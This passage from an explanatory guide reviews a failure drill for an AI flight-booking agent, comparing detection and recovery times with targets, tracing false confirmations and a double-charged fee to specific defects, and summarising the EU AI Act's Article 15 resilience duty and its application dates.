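| 10:41 | A check of the payments finds that one customer has paid the change fee twice, and staff refund it. |

The team then compares four measures with the targets it set before the drill.

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect: from the first false "success" until someone recognises a shared fault | 5 minutes | 11 minutes |
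| Time to recover: from the first false "success" until every booking, payment and message is right | 60 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Duplicated or lost actions | 0 | 1 duplicated, 0 lost |
| Customers misinformed | 0 | 2 of 16 |

The harness caught the problem within seconds in 14 runs, but it treated each as a separate case. The team can make the circuit breaker count failed read-backs as well as errors. If three failures in a row had opened the breaker, the agent would have stopped changing flights at 10:03, after three affected runs instead of 16.

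The two false confirmations came from an error handler that only wrote to a log, the same mistake that Yuan and colleagues found in a quarter of catastrophic failures. When a lookup goes unanswered, the handler should also hold the message back. The fee was charged twice because a member of staff charged it by hand while the harness was also completing the change, and neither had a record of the other's work. Opening a case should therefore lock its ledger entry, so that only one of them can act.

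The team writes a test for each of the three defects and repeats the drill. The repeat should use a different fault, because staff who have just practised on a false success will quickly recognise another.

### The legal duty in the EU

The European Commission's *Article 15*, part of the EU's AI Act, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from dealing with people or other systems. Developers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the article does not require such plans.

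An amendment signed in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, set the current dates for applying Article 15: 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products under Annex I. An agent that only changes bookings and issues refunds probably falls into neither group.
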